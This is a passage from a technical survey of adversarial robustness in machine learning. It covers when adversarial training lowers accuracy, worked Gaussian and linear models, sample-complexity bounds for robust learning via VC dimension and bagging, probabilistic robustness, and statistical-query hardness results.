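A model whose predictions the adversary cannot change can still have a high robust error, because robust error includes ordinary mistakes. Suppose the inputs in the example are Gaussian with variances 1, 1 and 10, and the adversary can add any multiple of $(0,1,1)$ between $-T$ and $T$. The robust error of the standard fit is then about $0.50+0.56\,T+0.25\,T^2$, while that of the invariant fit is 1.33 for every $T$. When $T$ is below about 1, the invariant fit has both higher standard error and higher robust error than the standard fit.

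*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, by Jacob Clarysse, Julia Hörrmann and Fanny Yang, proves that adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy in classification. It considers directed attacks, which concentrate on the part of the input that identifies the class. In the model, the first coordinate of $x$ is $yr/2$, where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the other $d-1$ coordinates are Gaussian noise, here with variance 1. The adversary can change only the first coordinate, by less than $r/2$, so the sign of that coordinate is a perfect classifier with or without an attack.

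The learner has fewer than $d-1$ examples and chooses the linear classifier with the largest margin, as logistic regression does if training runs long enough. In high dimensions the noise alone can separate so few points. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin available from the noise coordinates, which is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ when $n$ is much smaller than $d$. If the classifier puts weight $a$ on the first coordinate and weight $b$ on the best noise direction, with $a^2+b^2=1$, its smallest margin under the training attack is

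$$a\left(\frac r2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}\right)+b\,\gamma .$$

The best choice makes $a$ and $b$ proportional to $r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ and $\gamma$. Training against a stronger adversary thus shifts weight from the signal to the noise. On fresh data the noise coordinates carry no information, and the robust error is

$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\gamma}\right),$$

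where $\bar\Phi(t)$ is again the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. Raising $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ increases this error for every $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$, including zero.

With $d=1{,}000$, $n=50$ and $r=12$, which are settings from the paper's simulations, and an adversary with $\varepsilon=4.5$, $\gamma$ is about 4.4. Standard training then makes practically no errors on unaltered inputs and about 2% on attacked ones. Adversarial training against the same adversary raises these error rates to about 2% and 30%. With only five training examples, both methods do badly under attack, with error rates of about 26% for standard training and 44% for adversarial training. In this model, adversarial training is never the better choice when $n<d-1$.

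Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang found similar behaviour in neural networks with three visible attacks:

- **Masks.** The adversary places a black 2-by-2 square on a CIFAR-10 image. On small subsets of the training data, adversarial training gave a higher robust error than standard training, and on large subsets a lower one.
- **Lighting.** The adversary brightens or darkens a bird without changing the background, and the network has to distinguish water birds from land birds. Adversarial training increased robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and reduced it with more.
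- **Motion blur.** The adversary blurs only the bird. Adversarial training slightly increased robust error with 20 images but reduced it with 50.

The researchers tried every mask position and blur level at test time, and a fine grid of lighting levels, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain the results. They also separated robust error into ordinary mistakes and susceptibility, the share of test images on which an attack changes the network's prediction. In the bird experiments with 20 images, adversarial training lowered susceptibility a little but raised ordinary mistakes by more. In the mask experiments, searching more thoroughly for damaging masks during training made robust error worse, as the linear model suggests, although the usual advice is to train against the strongest attack available.

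These results apply to small samples and attacks that remove visible information about the class. They do not apply to all of CIFAR-10 with faint pixel changes, where adversarial training greatly improves robust accuracy.

### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that additional examples do not always reduce the drop in standard accuracy, which suggests that a shortage of data is not its only cause. They study two Gaussian classes with independent features, where feature $j$ has mean $y\mu_j$ with $\mu_j\ge0$. The learner chooses weights between $-1$ and $1$ to minimise the average of $-y\langle w,x\rangle$, a linear loss that falls as scores on the correct side grow.

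Let $z_j$ be the average of $y$ times feature $j$ over the training set. Standard training gives feature $j$ a weight of $+1$ or $-1$, according to the sign of $z_j$. Robust training does the same if $|z_j|>\varepsilon$ and otherwise sets the weight to zero, because the adversary could cancel the apparent signal. For a single feature with mean $\mu$, the expected standard loss of the robust learner exceeds that of the standard learner by

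$$\mu\,\big[\Pr(0<z<\varepsilon)-\Pr(-\varepsilon<z<0)\big].$$

The first probability is the chance that robust training drops a weight with the right sign, and the second is the chance that it drops one with the wrong sign. The table gives the gap for $\mu=1$ and a standard deviation of 2.

| Training examples | Gap for $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Gap for $\varepsilon=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.087 |
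| 4 | 0.058 | 0.380 |
| 16 | 0.115 | 0.796 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.994 |

Chen and colleagues give large-sample limits twice as high as this formula implies. Those limits would require the robust learner to reverse the sign of a weight, but setting the weight to zero gives a lower robust loss. The factor of two does not affect the trends.

When $\varepsilon=1.5$, the gap grows towards 1 as the training data increases. This is a population conflict because the adversary can shift the feature by more than its mean, so the best robust rule ignores a feature that is useful on unaltered inputs. With many features, the gap that remains with unlimited data is the sum of the feature means that are smaller than $\varepsilon$.

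When $\varepsilon=0.5$, there is no population conflict, but the gap still grows at first. With one example, the sign of $z$ is often wrong, so the standard learner gains little from using it. With 16 examples the sign is usually right, but $z$ still often falls below 0.5, and the robust learner then drops a useful feature. With 100 examples, $z$ almost always exceeds 0.5 and both learners use the feature. The widening stage lasts for a number of examples of order

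$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the feature. This can be arbitrarily long if $\varepsilon$ is close to $\mu$. A gap that is still growing at the largest available sample, as in the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence of a population conflict.

Chen and colleagues prove similar trends for features that take only two values. The gap can also persist with unlimited data in this setting. Unless the adversary can turn one value into the other, it persists because the classifier is restricted to linear rules, as in the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues.

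In their simulations of regression with a single Gaussian input, a true weight of 1 and noisy labels, the gap in standard error between robust and standard training widened with more data even for $\varepsilon=0.05$. The alterations change the true output here, so robustness and accuracy conflict for every positive $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ the conflict is small, because the best robust weight is about 0.96, which adds only about 0.0017 to the standard error. Most of the widening occurs because the standard fit is so unstable with very few examples that robust training has the lower standard error, and this advantage disappears as data accumulate.

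### Samples per dimension

Linear loss makes these formulas simple but ignores how far a score lies from the decision boundary. In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) study more realistic losses, such as logistic loss. They let the number of examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ grow together with a fixed ratio $n/d$, and derive exact values for the standard and robust accuracy of a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes.

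The behaviour changes at a critical value of $n/d$, below which some linear classifier labels the whole training set correctly under every allowed alteration and above which none does. This value depends on the class means, the covariance, and the type and strength of the attack.

| Attack used in training | Effect on standard accuracy below the critical ratio | Effect above it |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ($\ell_2$) | none | improves it |
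| Largest change per coordinate ($\ell_\infty$) | lowers it | improves it for weak attacks, then lowers it |

Below the critical ratio, the result in the first row holds because an $\ell_2$ adversary reduces every training margin by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$, which is the same for all weight vectors of length 1. The classifier with the largest margin therefore stays the same, and adversarial training changes neither standard nor robust accuracy. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary reduces the margins by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1$, which varies between vectors of the same length and is smaller when a few weights are large and the rest are near zero. The directed attack of Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang reduces the margins by $\varepsilon|\theta_1|$, which penalises only the useful weight.

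With a fixed training set, a stronger attack can also move the problem across the critical point by making robust separation harder. This explains why Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that, under $\ell_\infty$ training, standard accuracy falls, rises and falls again as the attack grows stronger. Two experiments at different attack strengths could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the trade-off.

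*A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2025) describes an earlier exact formula by Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani for the trade-off in linear regression with Gaussian inputs, identity covariance and an $\ell_2$ adversary. As $n/d$ grows, the formula approaches a limit that no estimator can beat. For example, when $\theta^*$ has length 1, the noise has variance 0.25 and the adversary has $\varepsilon=0.5$, standard training with unlimited data finds $\theta^*$, which has an error of 0.25 on clean inputs and a robust error of 0.90. The weights that minimize robust error are about $0.73\,\theta^*$, which raises the error on clean inputs to 0.32 and lowers the robust error to 0.79.

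This conflict exists even though $\Sigma$ is the identity, because the adversary can change the true output. In the minimum-norm theorem, identity covariance is safe only because the perturbations leave the true output unchanged.

The same shrinkage can improve standard accuracy when data are scarce. With $n/d=\rho>1$, the ordinary least-squares fit has an expected standard error of about $0.25+0.25/(\rho-1)$. Multiplying its weights by 0.73 is a simple stand-in for robust training:

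| Examples per dimension | Standard error of least squares | After multiplying the weights by 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 2.6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| unlimited | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Shrinking the weights helps when there are fewer than about 2.6 examples per dimension because it reduces noise in the fitted weights, and hurts when there are more because there is little noise left to reduce. Tsipras and colleagues also found that robust training helped with few examples and hurt with many on images. The order was reversed on the staircase, where the alterations left the true output unchanged.

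Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, confirms the link with shrinkage for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. Each update uses a fresh example, and the paper derives exact learning curves as a function of the number of examples per dimension. For $\ell_2$ adversarial least squares on Gaussian inputs, the error evolves, up to constant factors, as in ordinary least squares with an added penalty on long weight vectors, and the strength of this penalty changes during training. If training converges, it ends at the solution of ridge regression, the standard method with such a penalty.

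Sabelli also argues that optimisation can fail even in a convex problem. In ordinary least squares without noise, a suitable constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the minimum. In the adversarial version, no constant step size guarantees this, so a poorly chosen one can keep the learner from reaching the best robust fit.

Bahmani gives a bound that holds for any predictor and any distribution, not only for linear models and Gaussian data. For mean squared error, the sum of standard and robust error is at least one third of the average squared change in output that the adversary can cause. So if the output of every accurate predictor changes sharply under small alterations to the input, a robust predictor must be less accurate, however many examples there are. This generality makes the bound loose. In the regression example, the full bound guarantees only that the two errors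 of $\theta^*$ sum to at least 0.17, while the true sum is 1.15.

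## How many extra samples robustness can require at most

In the Gaussian model, robust learning needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a logarithmic factor. The increase could be larger on other problems, but several theorems bound it. The simplest applies whenever the learner can list the candidate classifiers.

### Choosing from a list

Bubeck and colleagues consider a learner with a list of $N$ classifiers. For every distribution the learner might face, at least one classifier on the list has a robust error of at most $\beta$. The learner uses RERM, so it picks the classifier on the list with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Its robust error is then at most $\beta+\alpha$, provided the number of examples is at least of order

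$$\frac{\beta+\alpha}{\alpha^2}\,\log N .$$

The case $\beta=0$ shows why the logarithm appears. A classifier with a robust error above $\alpha$ makes no robust mistakes on $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^n\le e^{-\alpha n}$. The probability that at least one such classifier on the list makes no robust mistakes is at most $Ne^{-\alpha n}$, which is below one third when $n\ge(\log N+1.1)/\alpha$. For $\alpha=1\%$, about 1,500 examples are enough for a million candidates, and about 2,900 are enough for a trillion.

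Requiring robustness does not increase this sample count. The argument needs only a yes-or-no test for each classifier and example, and it works equally well whether the test checks the label on the original example or on every allowed alteration of it. Checking every alteration may take a long search through the perturbation set, and the list of classifiers may be exponentially long, but sample complexity does not include computing time.

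Bubeck and colleagues apply the theorem to the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, which they treat as essentially a set of $2^d$ possible distributions. The logarithm of $2^d$ is $0.69\,d$, so the number of examples needed is at most of order $d$. For $d=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=1\%$, the formula gives about 693,000 examples, but in the worked example, averaging four examples was enough for robustness. The bound is this loose because the theorem doesn't use the Gaussian structure.

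Many problems involve infinitely many distributions. Bubeck and colleagues then cover the family with a finite set of representatives. A representative may differ from the true distribution in two ways: a small share of the probability may lie anywhere, which adds to the error, and all of it may have moved by a small distance, which uses up some of the robustness. They apply this to classes of images that a neural network can generate, at least approximately, from Gaussian noise. If the generator has $\ell$ layers, $m$ weights of size at most $B$ and at most $d$ units per layer, the logarithm of the number of representatives is at most of order

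$$m\,\ell\,\log(dB/\alpha).$$

Bubeck and colleagues count this as evidence against the view that robustness needs too much data. It shows that the number of examples need not grow exponentially. But the bound does not rule out a severe shortage of data for a generator with ten million weights and 20 layers, since $m\ell$ alone is then 200 million and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

### VC dimension and its dual

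Most classes of classifiers are infinite, and learning theory measures their richness by VC dimension, written $V$ here. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules on a line that answer $+1$ from some threshold onward and $-1$ before it has $V=1$. These rules can give a single point either label, but they can never label the left of two points $+1$ and the right one $-1$.

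On $n$ points, a class of VC dimension $V$ produces at most $(en/V)^V$ different labellings when $n\ge V$. The logarithm of this number grows only like $V\log n$, so an infinite class of VC dimension $V$ behaves much like a finite one. In ordinary learning, if some member of the class makes no errors, order $V/\alpha$ examples are enough to reach an error of $\alpha$, and for the worst distribution no learner can succeed with fewer, up to a constant factor.

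The dual VC dimension $V^*$ reverses the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers for which every combination of answers occurs at some input. Threshold rules have $V^*=1$, because any point that passes the higher of two thresholds also passes the lower one, so two rules give only three of the four combinations. In general, $V^*$ is less than $2^{V+1}$. For linear rules, $V$ and $V^*$ are of the same order, but for some classes $V^*$ is exponential in $V$.

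A proper learner must output a member of the class, while an improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote of members. In ordinary learning, a proper learner is enough, because picking a member that fits the training set works for every class of finite VC dimension.

### A perfect robust fit that does not generalise

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that robust learning is different. Their counterexample uses $3m$ inputs, all labeled $+1$, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier in the class is vulnerable on its own choice of $m$ of these inputs. In the perturbation set of each of those $m$ inputs, it outputs $-1$ at one point where every other classifier outputs $+1$. It outputs $+1$ everywhere else.

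The VC dimension of this class is at most one. Two private points of the same classifier always receive equal labels, two private points of different classifiers never both receive $-1$, and every other point always receives $+1$. So no pair of points can receive all four combinations of labels. But the class has many patterns of *robust* errors, since it contains a classifier for every choice of $m$ vulnerable inputs. A low VC dimension therefore does not limit the number of robust-error patterns, which are the ones that matter for RERM.

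Suppose one member of the class is the target, and the data come only from the $2m$ inputs on which it is robust. A proper learner that sees $m$ examples can easily find a member that is robust on all of them, but that member still has $m$ vulnerable inputs, all among the inputs the learner has not seen. At least half of the unseen inputs are among the $2m$ that the data come from, and the learner cannot tell which. On average over the possible targets, the member it chooses is therefore vulnerable on at least $m/2$ of those $2m$ inputs, so its robust error is at least one quarter. For some target, the robust error therefore exceeds one eighth with probability at least one seventh.

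Montasser and colleagues then combine such classes for every $m$ into one class, still of VC dimension at most one. For every proper learner, including RERM, no amount of data is enough to guarantee success on this class. This resembles the first puzzle on CIFAR-10, a perfect robust fit with poor robust accuracy on fresh images, but not the second, because every classifier in the $3m$-input example has perfect standard accuracy.

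The learner has enough information in this example. The rule that always answers $+1$ makes no errors with or without an adversary, but it is not in the class. An improper learner can produce this rule by taking a majority vote of any three different members of the class, because only one classifier errs at each private point.

Montasser and colleagues prove that voting works for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. Their learner trains RERMs on many small subsets of the data and combines them by boosting, a method that trains classifiers in sequence and gives more weight to the points that earlier ones got wrong. The final vote depends on only about $VV^*$ of the training examples, yet it is robust on all of them, and a rule with both properties generalises. The number of examples is at most of order

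$$\frac{VV^*}{\alpha}\,\log\frac{VV^*}{\alpha},$$

apart from a term for the confidence level. For $V=10$, the product $VV^*$ can be as large as 20,470, whereas ordinary learning has 10 in its place. From 2019 until 2026, nobody knew whether robustness could really be that expensive.

### The exponential factor disappears

Two preprints settled this within weeks of each other. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, by Steve Hanneke and Amirreza Shaeiri, both prove that if some member of the class has no robust error, then order

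$$\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha}$$

examples give a robust error of at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This holds for every perturbation set. Ordinary learning is the special case in which the adversary can do nothing, so the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

Both learners use bagging, an old technique that trains the same kind of model, here a RERM, on many random samples of the training set and takes a majority vote. Montasser draws each sample with replacement from an initial segment of the data. Hanneke and Shaeiri use a version they call binomial bagging, which keeps each training example with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Their idealised learner takes the majority vote of the models trained on all possible subsets.

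A vote among RERMs can succeed where a single RERM fails because the adversary has to choose one altered input to use against all of them. A single RERM is vulnerable if it is wrong anywhere in the perturbation set. If different RERMs are wrong at different points, the adversary can fool each one separately but not most of them with the same input. Montasser states this precisely. For a typical fresh example, only a small share of RERMs are wrong at the worst altered input, even when each RERM is likely to be wrong at some altered input.

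### The leave-one-out proof

In their proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri take $n$ examples on which some member of the class is perfectly robust. They remove one example, train the vote on the others, and test it on every alteration of the removed example. They repeat this for each example and let $q$ be the number of tests that the vote fails. They show that $q\le60V$, however large $n$ is.

1. For each failed test $i$, choose an altered input $z_i$ that the vote got wrong. At least half of the RERMs trained without example $i$ are wrong at $z_i$. All the RERMs trained with example $i$ are right there, because they fit that example robustly. Half of all subsets omit example $i$, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce a RERM that is wrong at $z_i$.

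2. The average RERM is therefore wrong at $q/4$ or more of the $q$ altered inputs. No RERM can be wrong at more than $q$ of them, so at least one sixteenth of the subsets must produce RERMs that are wrong at $q/5$ or more.

3. The altered inputs are now fixed points, so VC dimension limits the number of error patterns on them to $(eq/V)^V$ when $q\ge V$. One particular pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least a share
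$$\frac{1}{16}\left(\frac{V}{eq}\right)^{V}$$
of all subsets.

4. Any subset that produces this pattern must omit every example whose altered input its RERM gets wrong. That means at least $q/5$ specified examples, and coin tosses omit all of them with probability at most $2^{-q/5}$.

Steps 3 and 4 together give

$$2^{q/5}\;\le\;16\left(\frac{eq}{V}\right)^{V}.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only polynomially, so $q$ cannot be large. For $V=1$ and $q=60$, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,610, which is a contradiction.

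A held-out training example is statistically no different from a fresh one, so the expected robust error of a vote trained on $n-1$ examples is at most $60V/n$. With $V=10$, about 60,000 examples guarantee an expected robust error of at most 1%. For a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri train such votes on initial segments of the data, using many different lengths, and take a majority of the votes.

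Step 3 avoids the problem in the counterexample by fixing one altered input per example, chosen to be the worst for the vote, and judging every RERM on that same input. Robust errors can form a huge number of patterns because the worst alteration differs from one classifier to the next. Once the altered inputs are fixed, ordinary VC theory applies.

### When no member of the class is perfectly robust

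The assumption of a perfectly robust member is unrealistic for photographs. Let $R^*$ be the lowest robust error in the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a version of their learner has a robust error of at most

$$R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,\big(V+\log(1/\delta)\big)}{n}}+\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

for some universal constant $C$. To come within $\alpha$ of $R^*$, it needs at most order $V/\alpha^2$ examples at a fixed confidence level, and fewer if $R^*$ is small. This again matches ordinary learning. The learner can no longer use a simple majority, so it records what share of RERMs vote for each label and chooses the cut-off on examples it has set aside. Montasser's bound for this case has an additional factor of order $\log^2 n$ multiplying $V$.

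The result also limits the drop in standard accuracy, the second puzzle. Standard error never exceeds robust error, so the formula's bound on robust error also applies to standard error. If the class contains a classifier with 2% robust error, then with enough examples the vote's standard error is at most slightly above 2%. A larger drop must come from too few examples, a different learner, or a class whose best robust error is high.

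Both papers are recent preprints and may change. Their results for the perfectly robust case match, which is somewhat reassuring because the arguments differ and Hanneke and Shaeiri report finding theirs independently. The sharper formula for $R^*>0$ comes only from Hanneke and Shaeiri's paper.

### How many robust fits a vote needs

A vote over all $2^n$ subsets is impossible to compute, but a random selection of subsets is enough. Montasser's learner needs on the order of $V^*$ RERMs in total, apart from a term for the confidence level. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner needs about that many, plus a logarithmic term, for each initial segment of the data it uses, and the number of segments grows in proportion to $n$. Either learner can train all its RERMs in parallel. The 2019 boosting method had to run sequentially, and Montasser estimates that it needs on the order of $n^V$ calls to RERM.

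Montasser also proves that the dependence on $V^*$ is unavoidable for learners that know the class only through the classifiers RERM returns. For every $V$ there are classes with $V^*=2^{V+1}-1$ on which any learner that makes fewer than $V^*$ calls to RERM has robust error above one fifth with probability at least one third, on some distribution where perfect robustness is possible, however many training examples it gets. For $V=10$, the learner needs at least 2,047 calls. By contrast, in ordinary learning a vote among three fitted classifiers has the optimal sample complexity for every class.

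In the proof, the learner has made fewer than $V^*$ calls and has probably not received the perfectly robust classifier. For Montasser's class, there are then two inputs with opposite correct labels, and each returned classifier gives both inputs the same label. The learner cannot work out which input is positive, however it combines the returned classifiers. The adversary presents the positive input when the true label is positive and the other input when it is negative, so the learner is wrong about half the time whatever it answers.

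In the worst case, robustness requires no extra data but a great many extra training runs. The worst case need not be typical, since $V^*$ is about as small as $V$ for linear rules and at most polynomial in $V$ for simple feed-forward networks. The number of runs also doesn't account for the time each RERM takes, which may be prohibitive.

#### A single RERM on digital images

RERM can fail with unlimited data only if the perturbation sets are infinite, because each classifier needs its own private points. For digital images, the perturbation sets are finite. Montasser cites a result of Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour that if the adversary has at most $k$ options for each input, a single RERM succeeds with order $V\log(k)/\alpha$ examples, up to further logarithmic factors.

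On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8$, each of the 3,072 colour values can take at most 17 values, so $k$ is at most $17^{3072}$ and its natural logarithm is at most about 8,700. RERM would therefore succeed on such images with enough data, but its guarantee may require thousands of times as many examples as the guarantee for ordinary learning. RERM can actually need some of these extra examples. Perturbation sets of this size can hold the private points of the $3m$-input class for $m$ up to about 4,500, so RERM could fail after seeing 4,500 examples of a task whose VC dimension is one.

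The example shows that a model can fit its training data perfectly and robustly but still lack robustness on new data, even when the training data contain enough information to learn a robust model. Adversarially trained networks may not behave like this artificial class, and Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among such networks would improve robustness on new data.

### Why the Gaussian gap remains

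Hanneke and Shaeiri summarise their theorem as "no additional distribution-free statistical cost". The theorem compares only worst cases over all distributions, so it is consistent with the gap in the Gaussian model.

Linear rules that pass through the origin have VC dimension $d$, and the two settings compare as follows.

| | Examples for ordinary learning | Examples for robust learning |
|---|---|---|
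| Hardest distribution for linear rules | order $d/\alpha$ | order $d/\alpha$ |
| Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues | 1 | order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$, up to a logarithm |

Both ordinary and robust learning need far fewer samples on the Gaussian problem than in the worst case. The reduction is larger for ordinary learning, which accounts for the $\sqrt d$ gap between them.

The gap on a single distribution can be larger than $\sqrt d$. Suppose each input from the hardest distribution for linear rules gets one more coordinate, equal to the label times a small number, and the adversary can erase this coordinate but change nothing else. An ordinary learner that knows about the coordinate can read the label from it without any training. A robust learner has to use the other coordinates, which takes order $d/\alpha$ examples. The 2026 theorems allow this gap because they limit only the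 number of examples a robust learner needs.

Robust learning can also be easier than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues consider the class of all possible classifiers on an infinite set, which no algorithm can learn in the ordinary sense, and an adversary who can turn any input into any other. Only the two constant rules can then have a robust error below 100%. If one of them is perfect, a single example is enough to identify it. Learning is this easy because the learner only has to match the most robust classifier in the class, which is a very low standard against this adversary.

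The theorems therefore do not show that CIFAR-10 has enough images for robust learning. Networks with millions of weights can have VC dimensions in the millions, and a bound such as $60V/n$ is then far above 1 for $n=50{,}000$. Yet ordinary training reaches 95% accuracy from those images, so photographs must be much easier for ordinary learning than the worst case. Distribution-free theorems cannot determine whether photographs are equally easy for robust learning. The theorems do rule out a general law that robustness multiplies the data requirement on every problem.

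### Robustness to most alterations

The counterexample for proper learners depends on isolated points that an adversary would have to hit exactly. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a weaker requirement that ignores such points. They count an error only if a perturbation drawn from a chosen distribution over the perturbation set fools the classifier with probability greater than $\rho$. Under a uniform distribution over a ball, single points have probability zero, so every classifier in the $3m$-input class is perfectly robust in this sense for any $\rho>0$.

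Robey and colleagues prove that this can reduce the number of examples needed. For every $\rho_0$ between 0 and one half, they construct a class for which full robustness takes order $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$ examples, while any $\rho$ between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$ takes only a constant number, as in ordinary learning. If $\rho_0$ is one in a million, the reduction is a factor of order 20. The class depends on $\rho_0$, so the theorem does not guarantee a reduction for a class chosen in advance.

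*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) shows that some classes of finite VC dimension still have no proper learner that matches the best member at the same $\rho$. If the learner only has to match the best member at a slightly stricter level $\rho^*<\rho$, the corresponding version of RERM works for every class of finite VC dimension.

The weaker requirement also reduces the conflict with standard accuracy. In a Gaussian model with a Euclidean adversary and any fixed $\rho$ between 0 and one half, the best linear rule's error under this requirement exceeds the Bayes classifier's standard error by only order $1/\sqrt d$. The gap is small because a random change in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to the direction that separates the classes, so it hardly affects the score.

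The price is that the classifier may have no protection against an actual adversary. Robey and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Images classified correctly under at least 99% of random alterations | Accuracy against a PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
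| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Probabilistic training kept almost all of the standard accuracy and did best against random alterations, but PGD still found a damaging alteration for nearly every image. The relaxed requirement suits applications where disturbances arise by chance, but not those where an attacker searches for the worst alteration, because the attacker can exploit the few alterations that the requirement ignores.

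## The view that robust learning is computationally hard

Learners that achieve robustness without extra data must fit the data robustly many times, and each fit may take exponential time. Bubeck and colleagues prove that some tasks require exponential time for every algorithm in one large family.

### Learning from averages alone

For each query, a learner in the SQ model chooses a function $h$ that gives each input a value between 0 and 1. It receives the average of $h$ over each class, with an error of up to $\tau$, but never sees individual examples. A learner with real data can estimate these averages from its sample, using roughly $T/\tau^2$ examples for $T$ queries of precision $\tau$. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent fit this model because they use the data only through averages such as the mean slope of the loss.

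Bubeck and colleagues construct a classification task in $d$ dimensions with three properties:

- A linear rule separates the classes, and standard methods find it in polynomial time.
- For any fixed distance $M$, the task can be set up so that some classifier withstands Euclidean changes of size $M$. By the theorem on choosing from a list, order $d$ examples are enough to learn such a classifier if computing time is unlimited.
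- For any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, the task can be set up so that an SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn a classifier that withstands changes of size $\varepsilon$. This remains true if the error $\tau$ is exponentially small.

Averages this precise would take exponentially many examples, more than any real data set contains. A learner that makes fewer queries than the bound requires cannot do even slightly better than chance under attack.

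### Two classes hidden in Gaussian noise

The construction starts with two distributions on a line that are easy to tell apart but have similar moments (the averages of $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on). The smallest useful case can be shown in a table.

| Distribution | Values | Moments 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | −1 and 1, each with probability 1/2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| $B$ | 0 with probability 2/3, −1.73 and 1.73 with probability 1/6 each | 0, 1, 0, 3 |
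| Standard Gaussian | every real number | 0, 1, 0, 3 |

Every value of $A$ is at least 0.73 from every value of $B$, so the coordinate's value identifies the distribution. But both distributions match the Gaussian's first three moments. With $m$ well-chosen values for $A$ and $m+1$ for $B$, both match the Gaussian's first $2m-1$ moments, and the distance between their values shrinks only like $1/\sqrt m$. Bubeck and colleagues then add a little Gaussian noise to each value.

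Next, they pick $k$ random perpendicular directions in $d$-dimensional space. Along each of these directions, one class follows $A$ and the other follows $B$. In all other directions, both classes are standard Gaussian noise. Anyone who knows the $k$ directions can classify an input by checking whether most of its projections lie near the values of $A$ or those of $B$. This rule is fast, and it is robust because the gaps along the $k$ directions combine to give a Euclidean distance of order $\sqrt{k/m}$ between the classes.

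A learner who does not know the directions gets almost no hint of where they are. Suppose there is one hidden direction, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between it and a direction that the learner tries. Projecting the first class onto the tried direction gives

$$c\,a+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;g,$$

where $a$ follows $A$ and $g$ is standard Gaussian. For the two-valued $A$ in the table, the first three moments of this projection are exactly Gaussian and the fourth is $3-2c^4$. In 10,000 dimensions a random direction typically has a $c$ of about 0.01, so the fourth moment differs from the Gaussian value by $2\times10^{-8}$. Detecting that difference takes on the order of $10^{17}$ examples. If the first 19 moments match, the remaining difference is of order $c^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$.

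The proof extends this to every possible query. Bubeck and colleagues take exponentially many candidate subspaces, any two nearly perpendicular, and show that any single query gives a noticeably non-Gaussian answer for only a tiny share of them. Each query therefore rules out few candidates. Unless the learner makes exponentially many queries, it will probably receive only answers that fit standard Gaussian noise in both classes.

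Even ordinary learning is hard at this stage, so Bubeck and colleagues make it easy by adding one coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other. A linear rule can determine the label from this coordinate, but an adversary with $\varepsilon>\rho$ can erase the difference between the classes. Nakkiran's second construction uses the same technique.

### How far statistical queries count as evidence

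The theorem needs no unproven assumption, but it covers only SQ algorithms. This excludes nearest-neighbour classification, which compares a new input with individual training examples. Bubeck and colleagues believe this method would fail too, because the distances from an input to the two classes have very similar distributions.

Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, is a more serious exception because it quickly solves some problems that take an SQ algorithm exponentially many queries. In 2018 the only known exceptions of this kind involved linear equations over finite number systems. The hidden-subspace task uses real numbers, so Bubeck and colleagues thought a polynomial-time algorithm for it would be a remarkable breakthrough. Their argument is reasonable evidence but not proof, because it relies on the failure of past attempts at other problems.

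The robustness in their example is also limited. The hidden classifier withstands changes of size at most about $\sqrt{\log d}$, while a typical input has length $\sqrt d$. For $d=10{,}000$, these are about 3 and 100, ignoring constants. They left open whether a task with much greater robustness must be easy. They thought the most important question was whether natural distributions can be hard in the same way, and noted that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is.

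### A cryptographic task

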